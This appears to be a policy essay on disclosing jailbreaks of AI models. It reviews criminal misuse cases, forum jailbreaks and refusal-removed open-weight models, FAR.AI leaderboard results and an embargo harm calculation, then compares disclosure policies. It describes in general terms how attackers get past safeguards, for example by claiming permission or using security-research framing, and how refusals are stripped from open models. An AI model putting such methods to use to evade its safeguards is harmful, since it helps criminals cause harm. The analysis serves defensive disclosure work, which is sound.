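Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak as more serious once it is public, but records of misuse only partly show how often criminals use published jailbreaks. Some criminals needed no jailbreak, and others made their own or got one from a forum. Misuse of an attack from published research would be the strongest evidence against publishing, but examples are very hard to find.

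### Misuse without a jailbreak

Much of what a criminal wants from a model looks like ordinary programming, so the request often contains nothing that would trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and ran agents around the clock to look for new flaws in security products. Anthropic describes both groups' tools and targets at length without mentioning a jailbreak. The groups may still have used one, since a company has good reason not to publish how someone got past its safeguards.

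OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts that Russian-speaking criminals were using to develop password stealers and a program for controlling victims' computers. The Ukrainian government has warned that Russia is building AI into its cyber operations. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of LameHug, malware that used an open-source language model to write its commands as it ran. A group linked to Russian military intelligence allegedly deployed it. These cases are good evidence that models are useful to attackers, but they have almost no bearing on whether researchers should publish jailbreaks.

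### Jailbreaks that criminals made or borrowed

The best evidence of how criminals get past refusals comes from their own prompt logs. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, described a large collection that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers often got past a refusal just by claiming to have permission. Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to help people who look for flaws professionally.

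The safeguards did sometimes hinder attackers. One attacker with little understanding of programming got a model to write tools for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected to later requests, but by then the attacker had the basic tools and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to one that someone had modified not to refuse.

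Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. He used a home-made jailbreak to get Google's Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and took over at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro thought these gains were small given how much he had automated.

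The most serious case involves Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign jihadists visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders how to use and jailbreak chatbots. Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

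Juelich didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, or test the group's methods on the latest safeguards. HSToday doesn't report where the trainers learned to jailbreak. They could have read research papers, but ordinary users were already sharing jailbreaks before the training began to spread. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. Shen and colleagues studied such prompts in *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after the best-known one.

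Criminals seem to have copied jailbreaks from these public collections more than they invented their own. In an early study of criminal forums, Sophos found people sharing well-known jailbreaks and little sign of new ones. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes a forum post that still advertised a ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. Stevens also found newer activity, including people testing jailbreaks on several models and automating the process.

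Most jailbreaks in circulation don't work very well. *PromptTrend* (2025) found success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, where researchers usually post their code. The GitHub figure also includes jailbreaks from people who aren't researchers, so it doesn't show that research attacks are less effective than others.

Someone who has a good jailbreak can sell a jailbroken model's output without revealing the jailbreak. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to run its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers may never have seen the jailbreaks or known who devised them.

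### No confirmed use of a research attack

Investigators did not trace the jailbreak to published research in any of these cases, so there are no confirmed cases of attackers using such research against commercial chatbots. The closest is a claim, repeated by Cyber Security News, that an attacker reused a modified version of Claude Fable 5's hidden instructions. The site advises caution about the claim, and leaked instructions are not a research attack.

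The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a jailbreak leaves few traces. Talos found an attacker who had used AI to expand published exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in web software, into a tool that stole data from 54 systems. Talos could trace the attack to the published code because the attacker's tools were built around that flaw. A jailbreak, however, appears only in the prompt, and the malware it helps produce normally looks like any other malware.

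Attack traffic occasionally contains evidence of a jailbreak. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (June 2026) described attackers who had presented their requests to models as legitimate security research. The models copied some of that wording into the attack code, and it turned up in traffic aimed at five applications. Defenders could therefore tell that the attackers had probably used a jailbreak, but not whether they had invented it or read about it.

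An investigator who has the full prompt may still be unable to tell where it came from, because people reword jailbreaks as they pass them on and many published ones resemble tricks users had already found. Talos and Trend Micro also saw only attackers who were careless enough to expose their files, and these attackers may be less likely than others to read research papers.

Still, judging from the logs, published attacks may have mattered so little because someone who can get malware written by claiming to have permission doesn't need to compute an adversarial suffix. Published attacks could matter more as safeguards improve. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That case was distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about two months of the period,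 so this is an early result.

### Open-weight models with their refusals removed

The link between published research and altered open-weight models is much clearer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues for one of the main methods of removing refusals. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 altered models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Others repackaged these models 8,164 times, mostly in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers.

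People were already altering models before the 2024 paper. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that the number of new altered models on Hugging Face had been growing since April 2023, and one prolific producer in 10a Labs' data had been using a different method since January 2024. The number grew much more sharply from November 2025, after a programmer released a free tool that could alter a model with a single command. Before that, altering a model required a working knowledge of its internals. Producers uploaded about 89 original altered models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

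The tool accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people were making about 155 models a month by other methods, so production would probably have grown without the tool, but by less. The main idea had been public for well over a year before the tool came out, so the increase is fairly good evidence that turning a technique into a tool for people who don't understand it can matter more than publishing the idea.

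How much harm these models have done is less certain. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended them. A language model classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its classifications by hand, and a program's presence on GitHub doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. The growth in applications also began in mid-2025, before the new tool, when altered models were becoming easier to install. Removing refusals doesn't always work fully. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

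The fraudster in Trend Micro's report is a possible link between this research and a crime. He built a chatbot for his subscribers on Venice.ai, a commercial service that offers uncensored models, including one it commissioned. But Trend Micro doesn't identify the chatbot's model, and the chatbot wasn't working when the company's researchers examined it. The attacker in Talos's logs who switched models is better evidence that criminals use altered models, though Talos doesn't report how that attacker's model was altered.

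Removing an altered model from one site does little to limit access once people have copied it. One account made 936, or about 11%, of the repackaged models. Its profile later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies remain available. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged models, so acting against those accounts could have slowed the spread of new ones.

The number of copies is hard to estimate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads for each of 11,598 altered models, or about 179 million in all. The true total for altered models is lower, because the most downloaded item on its list, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a standard release from Mistral. Anyone with an unaltered copy can also alter it later, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models by March 2026.

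An embargo can't protect downloaded copies of a model, because someone who wants to misuse one won't replace it with a safer version. Advance warning could help a company prepare its next model. But in November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described protections for open-weight models as still immature. It reported some promise in leaving harmful subjects out of the training data, since a model that never learned about them can't easily help with them, even after someone removes its refusals.

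### Defending against a class of attacks

Companies that host their own models can use a reported attack to train a defence. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested how few examples this takes. They took one example of each of several types of jailbreak and trained a classifier on machine-written variations. This cut the success rate of attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, which the classifier hadn't been trained to recognise, by a factor of more than 15. Anthropic later trained a classifier on machine-written variations of real attackers' prompts.

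Anthropic's results suggest that the approach also works outside a research benchmark. The approach needs examples, but a company that receives a private report can get them from it just as well as from a publication.

Companies now combine several defences. Anthropic deployed safeguard classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Some systems screen requests and answers, and can also monitor the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it is about to help with something dangerous.

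### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) used public attacks to compare these defences at four companies. The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote their own versions because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tried 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

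Each combination first had to succeed on small samples of harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive or cyber threats. The team then tested the successful combinations on 72 requests in each field where they had done well. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field, so a "universal" jailbreak didn't necessarily work in every field.

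| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert didn't try to tailor the attacks to either model, so someone who did might have found even more that worked. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also resisted every combination.

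The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took expertise to build, so an ordinary criminal couldn't necessarily jailbreak Grok for $58. The figures are more useful for comparing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for cyberattacks on Grok at $24, and says someone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

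The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check against human judgement, the automatic scoring missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those average rates, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The best jailbreaks may have produced fuller answers that were easier to recognise, but the scoring was clearly strict. It could also have missed some jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that worked on most requests.

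The zeros are also limited by sample size. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding none makes a higher share unlikely, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so a model could pass this test and still be vulnerable to that many combinations.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The results therefore show that two companies can stop a wide range of known, fixed attacks, which is easier than stopping a skilled attacker who keeps adjusting.

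FAR.AI decided what a harmful answer should contain by collecting answers from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Much of the harmful information Grok and Gemini gave may already have been available from a model anyone can download. The team didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and Grok or Gemini might have given better ones. But FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only models hosted by their makers, so it may leave out the model that is easiest to misuse.

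### Known defences that companies haven't deployed

FAR.AI argues that the weaknesses it found are "a choice, not a limit of technology", because every type of attack in the test has a defence that other companies already use. Google and SpaceXAI could read the same papers as Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google's and SpaceXAI's models were still vulnerable to hundreds of jailbreaks made from public techniques, attackers would probably learn more from another published attack than those two companies would.

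A comparison of two Grok models gives this argument some support. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. SpaceXAI may have worked on biology first, which would suggest that it can fix such problems when it chooses to. But the automatic scoring missed more jailbreaks in biology than in any other field, and the change could also be a side effect of other training.

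A company can also know that a defence exists without having one that works. Timm and colleagues credit the best results to more than a year of building and testing several layers. A company that started later could copy the general design from a paper, but it would still need its own training examples, classifiers adjusted to its own models, and experience running the system.

A company might also decide that the defences block too many harmless requests. The leaderboard can't show whether this objection is reasonable, because it includes only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would rank first. A fairer comparison would report both successful jailbreaks and harmless requests blocked.

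Even so, the trouble of stricter filtering is a weak excuse for failures on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI run popular commercial products with these defences, and stricter filters can't have been too much trouble in all of the hundreds of cases where a combination succeeded. Google doesn't accept jailbreak reports in its bug bounties, which also suggests that it gives the problem a lower priority.

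The leaderboard puts pressure on these companies without giving attackers a ready-made prompt. FAR.AI published each model's results and described the attacks in general terms, but withheld the details needed to repeat them. It sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, and offers it to governments, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers who apply. The final round of tests began in the week of 13 July and the leaderboard came out on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most just over two weeks to act on the results for Grok 4.5.

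## When holding back an attack reduces harm

The argument for releasing an attack in stages, as FAR.AI did with its jailbreaks, is that a delay prevents some of the harm by giving companies time to prepare before the attack reaches people who couldn't have found it themselves. The argument is weaker if attackers already have the attack, and it can fail if secrecy makes companies slower to fix the problem. AI developers had a similar dispute in 2019, when OpenAI held back a model.

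### GPT-2's release in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

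In May OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. Four academic groups studied potential misuse, detection and bias, with access to the larger versions under a legal agreement or through an interface OpenAI controlled. OpenAI watched public forums known for spreading disinformation. It saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Governments and skilled criminals are harder to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

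OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", but unlike in a software embargo, no vendor was writing a patch. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would let it look for biases, prepare for misuse and give the public time to adjust to such models. None of these tasks had an obvious end date, so OpenAI decided at each step whether it had seen enough to continue.

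It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar one, partly to show that others could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that once it had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, it couldn't stop a motivated group from reproducing the rest.

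A later attempt at staged release went worse. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model's parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A jailbreak is far smaller than a set of model parameters, so anyone who has one can leak it in a single message.

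### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

Critics of OpenAI's policy borrowed many of their arguments from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he argued that researchers needed access to such models because they were dangerous.

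Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that these arguments rely on features that software has and other fields may lack. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers often install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every affected building by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

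Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders also depends on whether an effective solution exists, how many more people will look for one after publication, and how hard that solution is to spread. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

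Different parts of a publication help people at different skill levels. An insight helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while ready-made code helps people with very little skill. The best reason to publish the idea behind a jailbreak but withhold the prompt is that the prompt mostly helps people who could never have written it, and there are many more of them than there are such experts.

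"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Its main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that nobody can patch.

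This reason doesn't carry over well to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about fake text and fake voices, almost three years before ChatGPT. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in the company's own model. A company that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, which is easier than getting people to install a patch. An open-weight model is much more like the locks. So their questions are more useful for jailbreaks than their conclusion is.

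Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that some other group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. By that standard, the JailbreakBench team's argument that most attack code was already public shouldn't have counted for much. The standard makes sense for research groups, which share conferences and can develop common norms. It makes less sense for a prompt that hundreds of hobbyists might find, because a researcher's silence doesn't affect whether someone like Pliny the Liberator publishes it.

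### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows when an embargo is worth having. The numbers are invented, and only the way they interact is of interest.

Suppose several vendors learn of an attack on day 0 and the finder publishes it on day *T*. Vendor *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of all use and fixes the problem after *t*ᵢ days. Let *h* be the daily harm when the attack is public and no vendor has fixed it, and assume that each vendor's part of the harm matches its share of use. While the attack is secret, a fraction *q* of that harm happens anyway, because other people rediscover the attack. If vendors take equally long to fix the problem in either case, and *T* falls within the period studied, an embargo saves:

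Saving = *h*(1 − *q*) × Σ *w*ᵢ · min(*t*ᵢ, *T*)

The term min(*t*ᵢ, *T*) is the number of embargo days on which vendor *i*'s model is still vulnerable. As an example, suppose there are three vendors, the embargo lasts 45 days, *q* = 0.2 and the period is one year.

| Vendor | Share of use | Day of fix | Harm if published at once | Harm the embargo saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 10*h* | 8*h* |
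| B | 0.3 | 60 | 18*h* | 10.8*h* |
| C | 0.2 | Never | 73*h* | 7.2*h* |
| Total | 1.0 | | 101*h* | 26*h* |

The embargo prevents about a quarter of the harm. Of the remaining 75*h*, 64*h* comes from vendor C after publication, and no embargo of ordinary length would reduce that by much. Permanently withholding the prompt might. Suppose the finder describes the attack on day 45 but never publishes the prompt. If the description causes half as much harm as the prompt would have, the total saving rises from 26*h* to about 60*h*. If the idea is nearly the whole attack, so that the description causes 90% as much harm, the saving is only about 33*h*. When some vendors will never fix the problem, withholding details can reduce harm more than waiting longer to publish.

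The result depends heavily on *q*. With *q* = 0.9, the same embargo saves only 3.25*h*. If a second finder is equally likely to turn up on any day and immediately causes as much harm as publication would, *q* averages 0.2 over 45 days when the chance of rediscovery in that time is about 37%. For *q* to average 0.9, rediscovery has to take only 4.5 days on average. Even the higher software estimate, a 20% chance within 90 days, gives a *q* of about 0.05. A private rediscovery also usually does less harm than a public prompt, so a *q* near 0.9 is realistic mainly when attackers had the attack, or one just as good, before the embargo began.

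Secrecy may also slow repairs. If vendor B takes until day 90 because nobody outside the company is watching, its model stays vulnerable to a public attack for 30 more days, which adds 9*h* of harm. The embargo still reduces total harm by 17*h* at *q* = 0.2, but at *q* = 0.9 it does 5.75*h* more harm than immediate publication. The two options do equal harm at a *q* of about 0.72.

### Software and AI models compared

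Each quantity in the calculation differs between software and AI models, and hosted models differ from downloaded ones at least as much.

| | Ordinary software | Model hosted by its maker | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | Usually a complete one | Usually partial, and a later version may lose it | None for existing copies |
| How fast is it? | Often weeks to write, then users have to install it | Days to months, with nothing to install | Only in the maker's next model |
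| Who gets a warning? | Coordinators can pass reports to all vendors | Finders mostly contact each company themselves | The maker, but rarely the people running copies |
| How often do others find it? | Estimates vary widely, and AI makes it more likely | Unknown, but similar attacks are common | Unknown, and attackers can search unobserved |
| Does publicity speed repair? | Yes, considerably | Sometimes | Hardly, since nobody can recall the copies |

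Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but Kuszmar found the Inception prompts still working on Claude long after Anthropic had marked his reports "resolved". The results in Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, fall between these views. 0DIN, the jailbreak buyer Hall was writing for, tried jailbreaks it already knew on three Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release.

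Anthropic had evidently stopped most of them, either by responding to particular reports or by improving its defences generally. Eleven is a minimum, because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. 0DIN also sells access to jailbreaks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the ones that still worked. Still, the drop from 130 to 11 is large enough that "no fix exists" seems too pessimistic for a company that works on its defences. Vendor A in the calculation is such a company. Vendor C could be a company that does nothing, or the maker of an open-weight model whose old copies remain in use.

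Hosted models are also faster to fix. Anthropic often takes one to ten days to change a classifier, and the change protects everyone who uses the hosted product at once. By contrast, a quarter of name servers still lacked the DNS patch after a month.

Secrecy prevents less harm as vendors fix their models, which favours short embargoes. Each extra day prevents harm equal to *h*(1 − *q*) multiplied by the share of use that is still vulnerable. In the example, this is 0.8*h* at the start, 0.4*h* after vendor A's fix and 0.16*h* after vendor B's. It never reaches zero because vendor C never fixes anything, so waiting until every model is safe would mean never publishing. It is more sensible to publish a description when the vendors working on a fix have finished, or when a set time limit runs out.

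### Vendors nobody warned

An embargo gives time only to vendors who know about the attack. If nobody tells vendor B until publication, it starts its 60 days of work on day 45 instead of day 0. B's users then face the same 60 days of public attacks as they would have with immediate publication, plus any harm from rediscovery during the embargo. This leaves them worse off by *q* × *w* × *T*, or 2.7*h* here, while A's users benefit. The total saving falls from 26*h* to 12.5*h*. Warning B therefore saves 13.5*h*, more than the embargo saves for any single vendor in the table.

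Software has coordinators for this purpose, and they will probably get busier. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the October disclosure of a group of flaws with Kaminsky's DNS disclosure, and expects many more cases involving several vendors as people use AI to search the code that different products share. For AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the twelve reporting systems they examined coordinate to some extent with other organisations. Finders still generally have to report to each affected developer. In 2025, X got seventeen days' notice while OpenAI got fifty, a mild example of the problem. Companies that build products on other firms' models are a bigger problem, since most of them aren't on anyone's notification list.

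### Rediscovery and close substitutes

One participant in the debate that Stanley started on the oss-security mailing list reported that independent groups using language models had rediscovered the same flaw and were reporting it to developers before its embargo ended. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that developers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, because an attacker could use a similar model and tell nobody. The participant gave no count, and duplicates are most common in software that many people are searching for flaws. But the report suggests that *q* for such flaws may be well above the older estimates.

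Nobody has a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, and an attacker doesn't need to rediscover the same jailbreak if another one works as well. On a model such as Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, a new one adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. Publishing it or keeping it secret then makes little difference, because *h* is small. On a model that resists nearly everything, a new universal jailbreak could add a great deal, and few people could find it independently. Embargoes are therefore most valuable for the best-defended models. Conveniently, the companies with the best defences have also tended to be the ones that respond to reports, though Kuszmar's experience with Anthropic is an exception.

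The worst case for someone who finds an attack is that it works on both strong and weak models. Keeping it secret protects the strong model's users but denies the weak model's customers a warning they could have used.

### Whether publicity speeds repair

Arora and colleagues found that software vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a public flaw on a given day as a secret one. This ratio offers a check on whether a delay from day 60 to day 90 is reasonable. If vendors also work two and a half times as fast in public, they get as much done in 45 days of secrecy as in 18 days after publication. Vendor B would then have 42 of its 60 days of work left at publication and would finish on day 87, close to day 90.

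The same slowdown would delay vendor A's finish from day 20 to day 47. With both delays, the embargo reduces harm by about 14*h* at *q* = 0.2 and increases it by about 17*h* at *q* = 0.9, with the break-even point at roughly *q* = 0.52. This calculation roughly adapts a statistical estimate from a different field, but it shows that the effect of publicity can easily matter as much as rediscovery.

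Both publicity and private disclosure have led companies to build defences against jailbreaks. The very public suspension of Fable 5 led Anthropic to produce a new classifier within three weeks, while Anthropic and OpenAI built defences against Boundary Point Jailbreaking when it was still private. Both cases involved a government body that the companies couldn't ignore. A finder with that kind of influence can probably risk a longer embargo than one who gets automated replies.

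Secrecy can also slow repairs for a reason unrelated to motivation. Bachmeyer argued in the same debate that the burdens of working under an embargo can lengthen the time to a patch. In open-source software, outsiders who could have helped don't know there is a problem. This matters less for AI companies, because only a company's own staff can change its hosted model, but outsiders can still think of defences. Other researchers proposed the filters against GCG within about six weeks of its publication. If a fix depends on outsiders, work on it starts at publication, so an embargo delays it just as failing to warn the vendor would delay the vendor's own fix.

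### What the calculation omits

The most serious simplification is the assumption that harm follows each vendor's share of use. Attackers can move to any model where the attack still works, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats the weakest model as the one that matters most. If attackers could switch freely and every model were equally useful to them, the harm would continue at *h* a day until the last vendor fixed the problem. Over a year it would total 365*h*, and a 45-day embargo would prevent 36*h*, or about 10% instead of 26%. Fixes by A and B would not reduce the harm while C stayed vulnerable. The true reduction is probably between these two estimates, because attackers do switch models, as one in Talos's logs did, but a less capable model may not help them as much.

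A finder who counts only the harm during an embargo will undervalue publication, because that count leaves out later benefits to research. The GCG code helped researchers across the whole field develop defences and benchmarks, but these benefits came months or years later. A 45-day delay would have reduced them only slightly, whereas permanently withholding the code would have prevented most of them.

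The formula also treats all users alike, so an embargo that protects large customers first looks just as good as one that protects everyone equally. In *AI Openness*, Saini describes companies that already give some customers early protection from software flaws found with AI. They pool the flaws in a private clearing house, develop fixes under embargo and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before disclosing anything publicly. One such service, Chainguard's Athena, launched on 15 June 2026 with members including the bank BNY and the networking company Cisco. The companies reason that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. That danger is real, but the arrangement leaves people outside it exposed for longest.

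*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to new models. Outside auditors chosen by the developer might worry about losing access if they reported unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry. The proposal would suit jailbreaks too, since a finder or vendor who picks the recipients can easily leave out critics and small competitors.

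The public may need to know about a risk that nobody has fixed. Customers can switch to a safer product or keep a vulnerable model away from sensitive systems, and legislators can ask why the problem persists. For most of this, they need to know which product failed and roughly how badly, but they don't need the prompt. Keeping a problem secret is therefore harder to justify than withholding the details of how to exploit it.

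### Transluce's policy and AEF-1

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses several of these features to separate security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026). To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be widely seen as undesirable, give malicious users meaningful help in causing harm soon, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

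Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about behavioural flaws, which include flattery, manipulation and most other weaknesses in safeguards. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the flaw in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If customers could use the information to choose a safer product and attackers would gain little from it, Transluce may publish without warning the developer.

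The policy lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but they don't fit its requirement for a specific fix well. Under a strict reading, a jailbreak that nobody can fix would count as a behavioural flaw, and Transluce could publish it without warning anyone, which is presumably not the intention. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold information if publishing it would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. For a vendor like C, the policy therefore relies on withholding details rather than on a deadline, and the calculation supports this approach.

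Under another exception, Transluce may keep back some attack strings so that it can later test whether a developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples in the report. This would have been useful for Inception. Kuszmar retested prompts that Anthropic had already seen. If he had kept some in reserve, he could also have tested whether any fix worked only on the prompts he had reported.

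Other parts of the policy work less well for cross-vendor attacks. If Transluce reasonably believes a vulnerability may transfer, it "may" tell the other developers. In the example, warning vendor B prevented more harm than the embargo did for any one vendor, so the policy should come closer to requiring such warnings. The policy also lets Transluce give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. When an attack affects only one vendor, this gives that vendor a good reason to improve its policy. But when an attack works across vendors, the finder may still keep an embargo for the other companies, which leaves the excluded company's users worse off than if the finder had published immediately. Many companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure policies, so this exception could apply quite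 often.

Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued the standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce's policy describes requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 as a duty to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities found during independent evaluations. If that description is accurate, two evaluators with very different disclosure deadlines could both comply.

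A public policy commits evaluators before they know what they will find or whose product will look bad. This matters because evaluators often depend on the companies they test. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist's employment question covers only current jobs at the company under evaluation or its direct competitors, so it misses recent employment and pending job offers. In Bak-Coleman's example, one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the evaluators could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

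Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. This criticism applies to disclosure too, though that isn't its subject. Under Transluce's policy, someone has to judge whether a developer's efforts deserve more than 60 days. An evaluator who hopes to work for that developer or get access again has a reason to allow more time.

### MLCommons' approach

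MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, faces a different problem because a benchmark compares many systems and stays in use for years. Maple and colleagues base release decisions on how severe a weakness is, how well attacks transfer, how easily attackers can use them at scale, and whether anyone can patch the affected systems. They consider disclosure especially risky for open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. They also ask whether a publication only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit.

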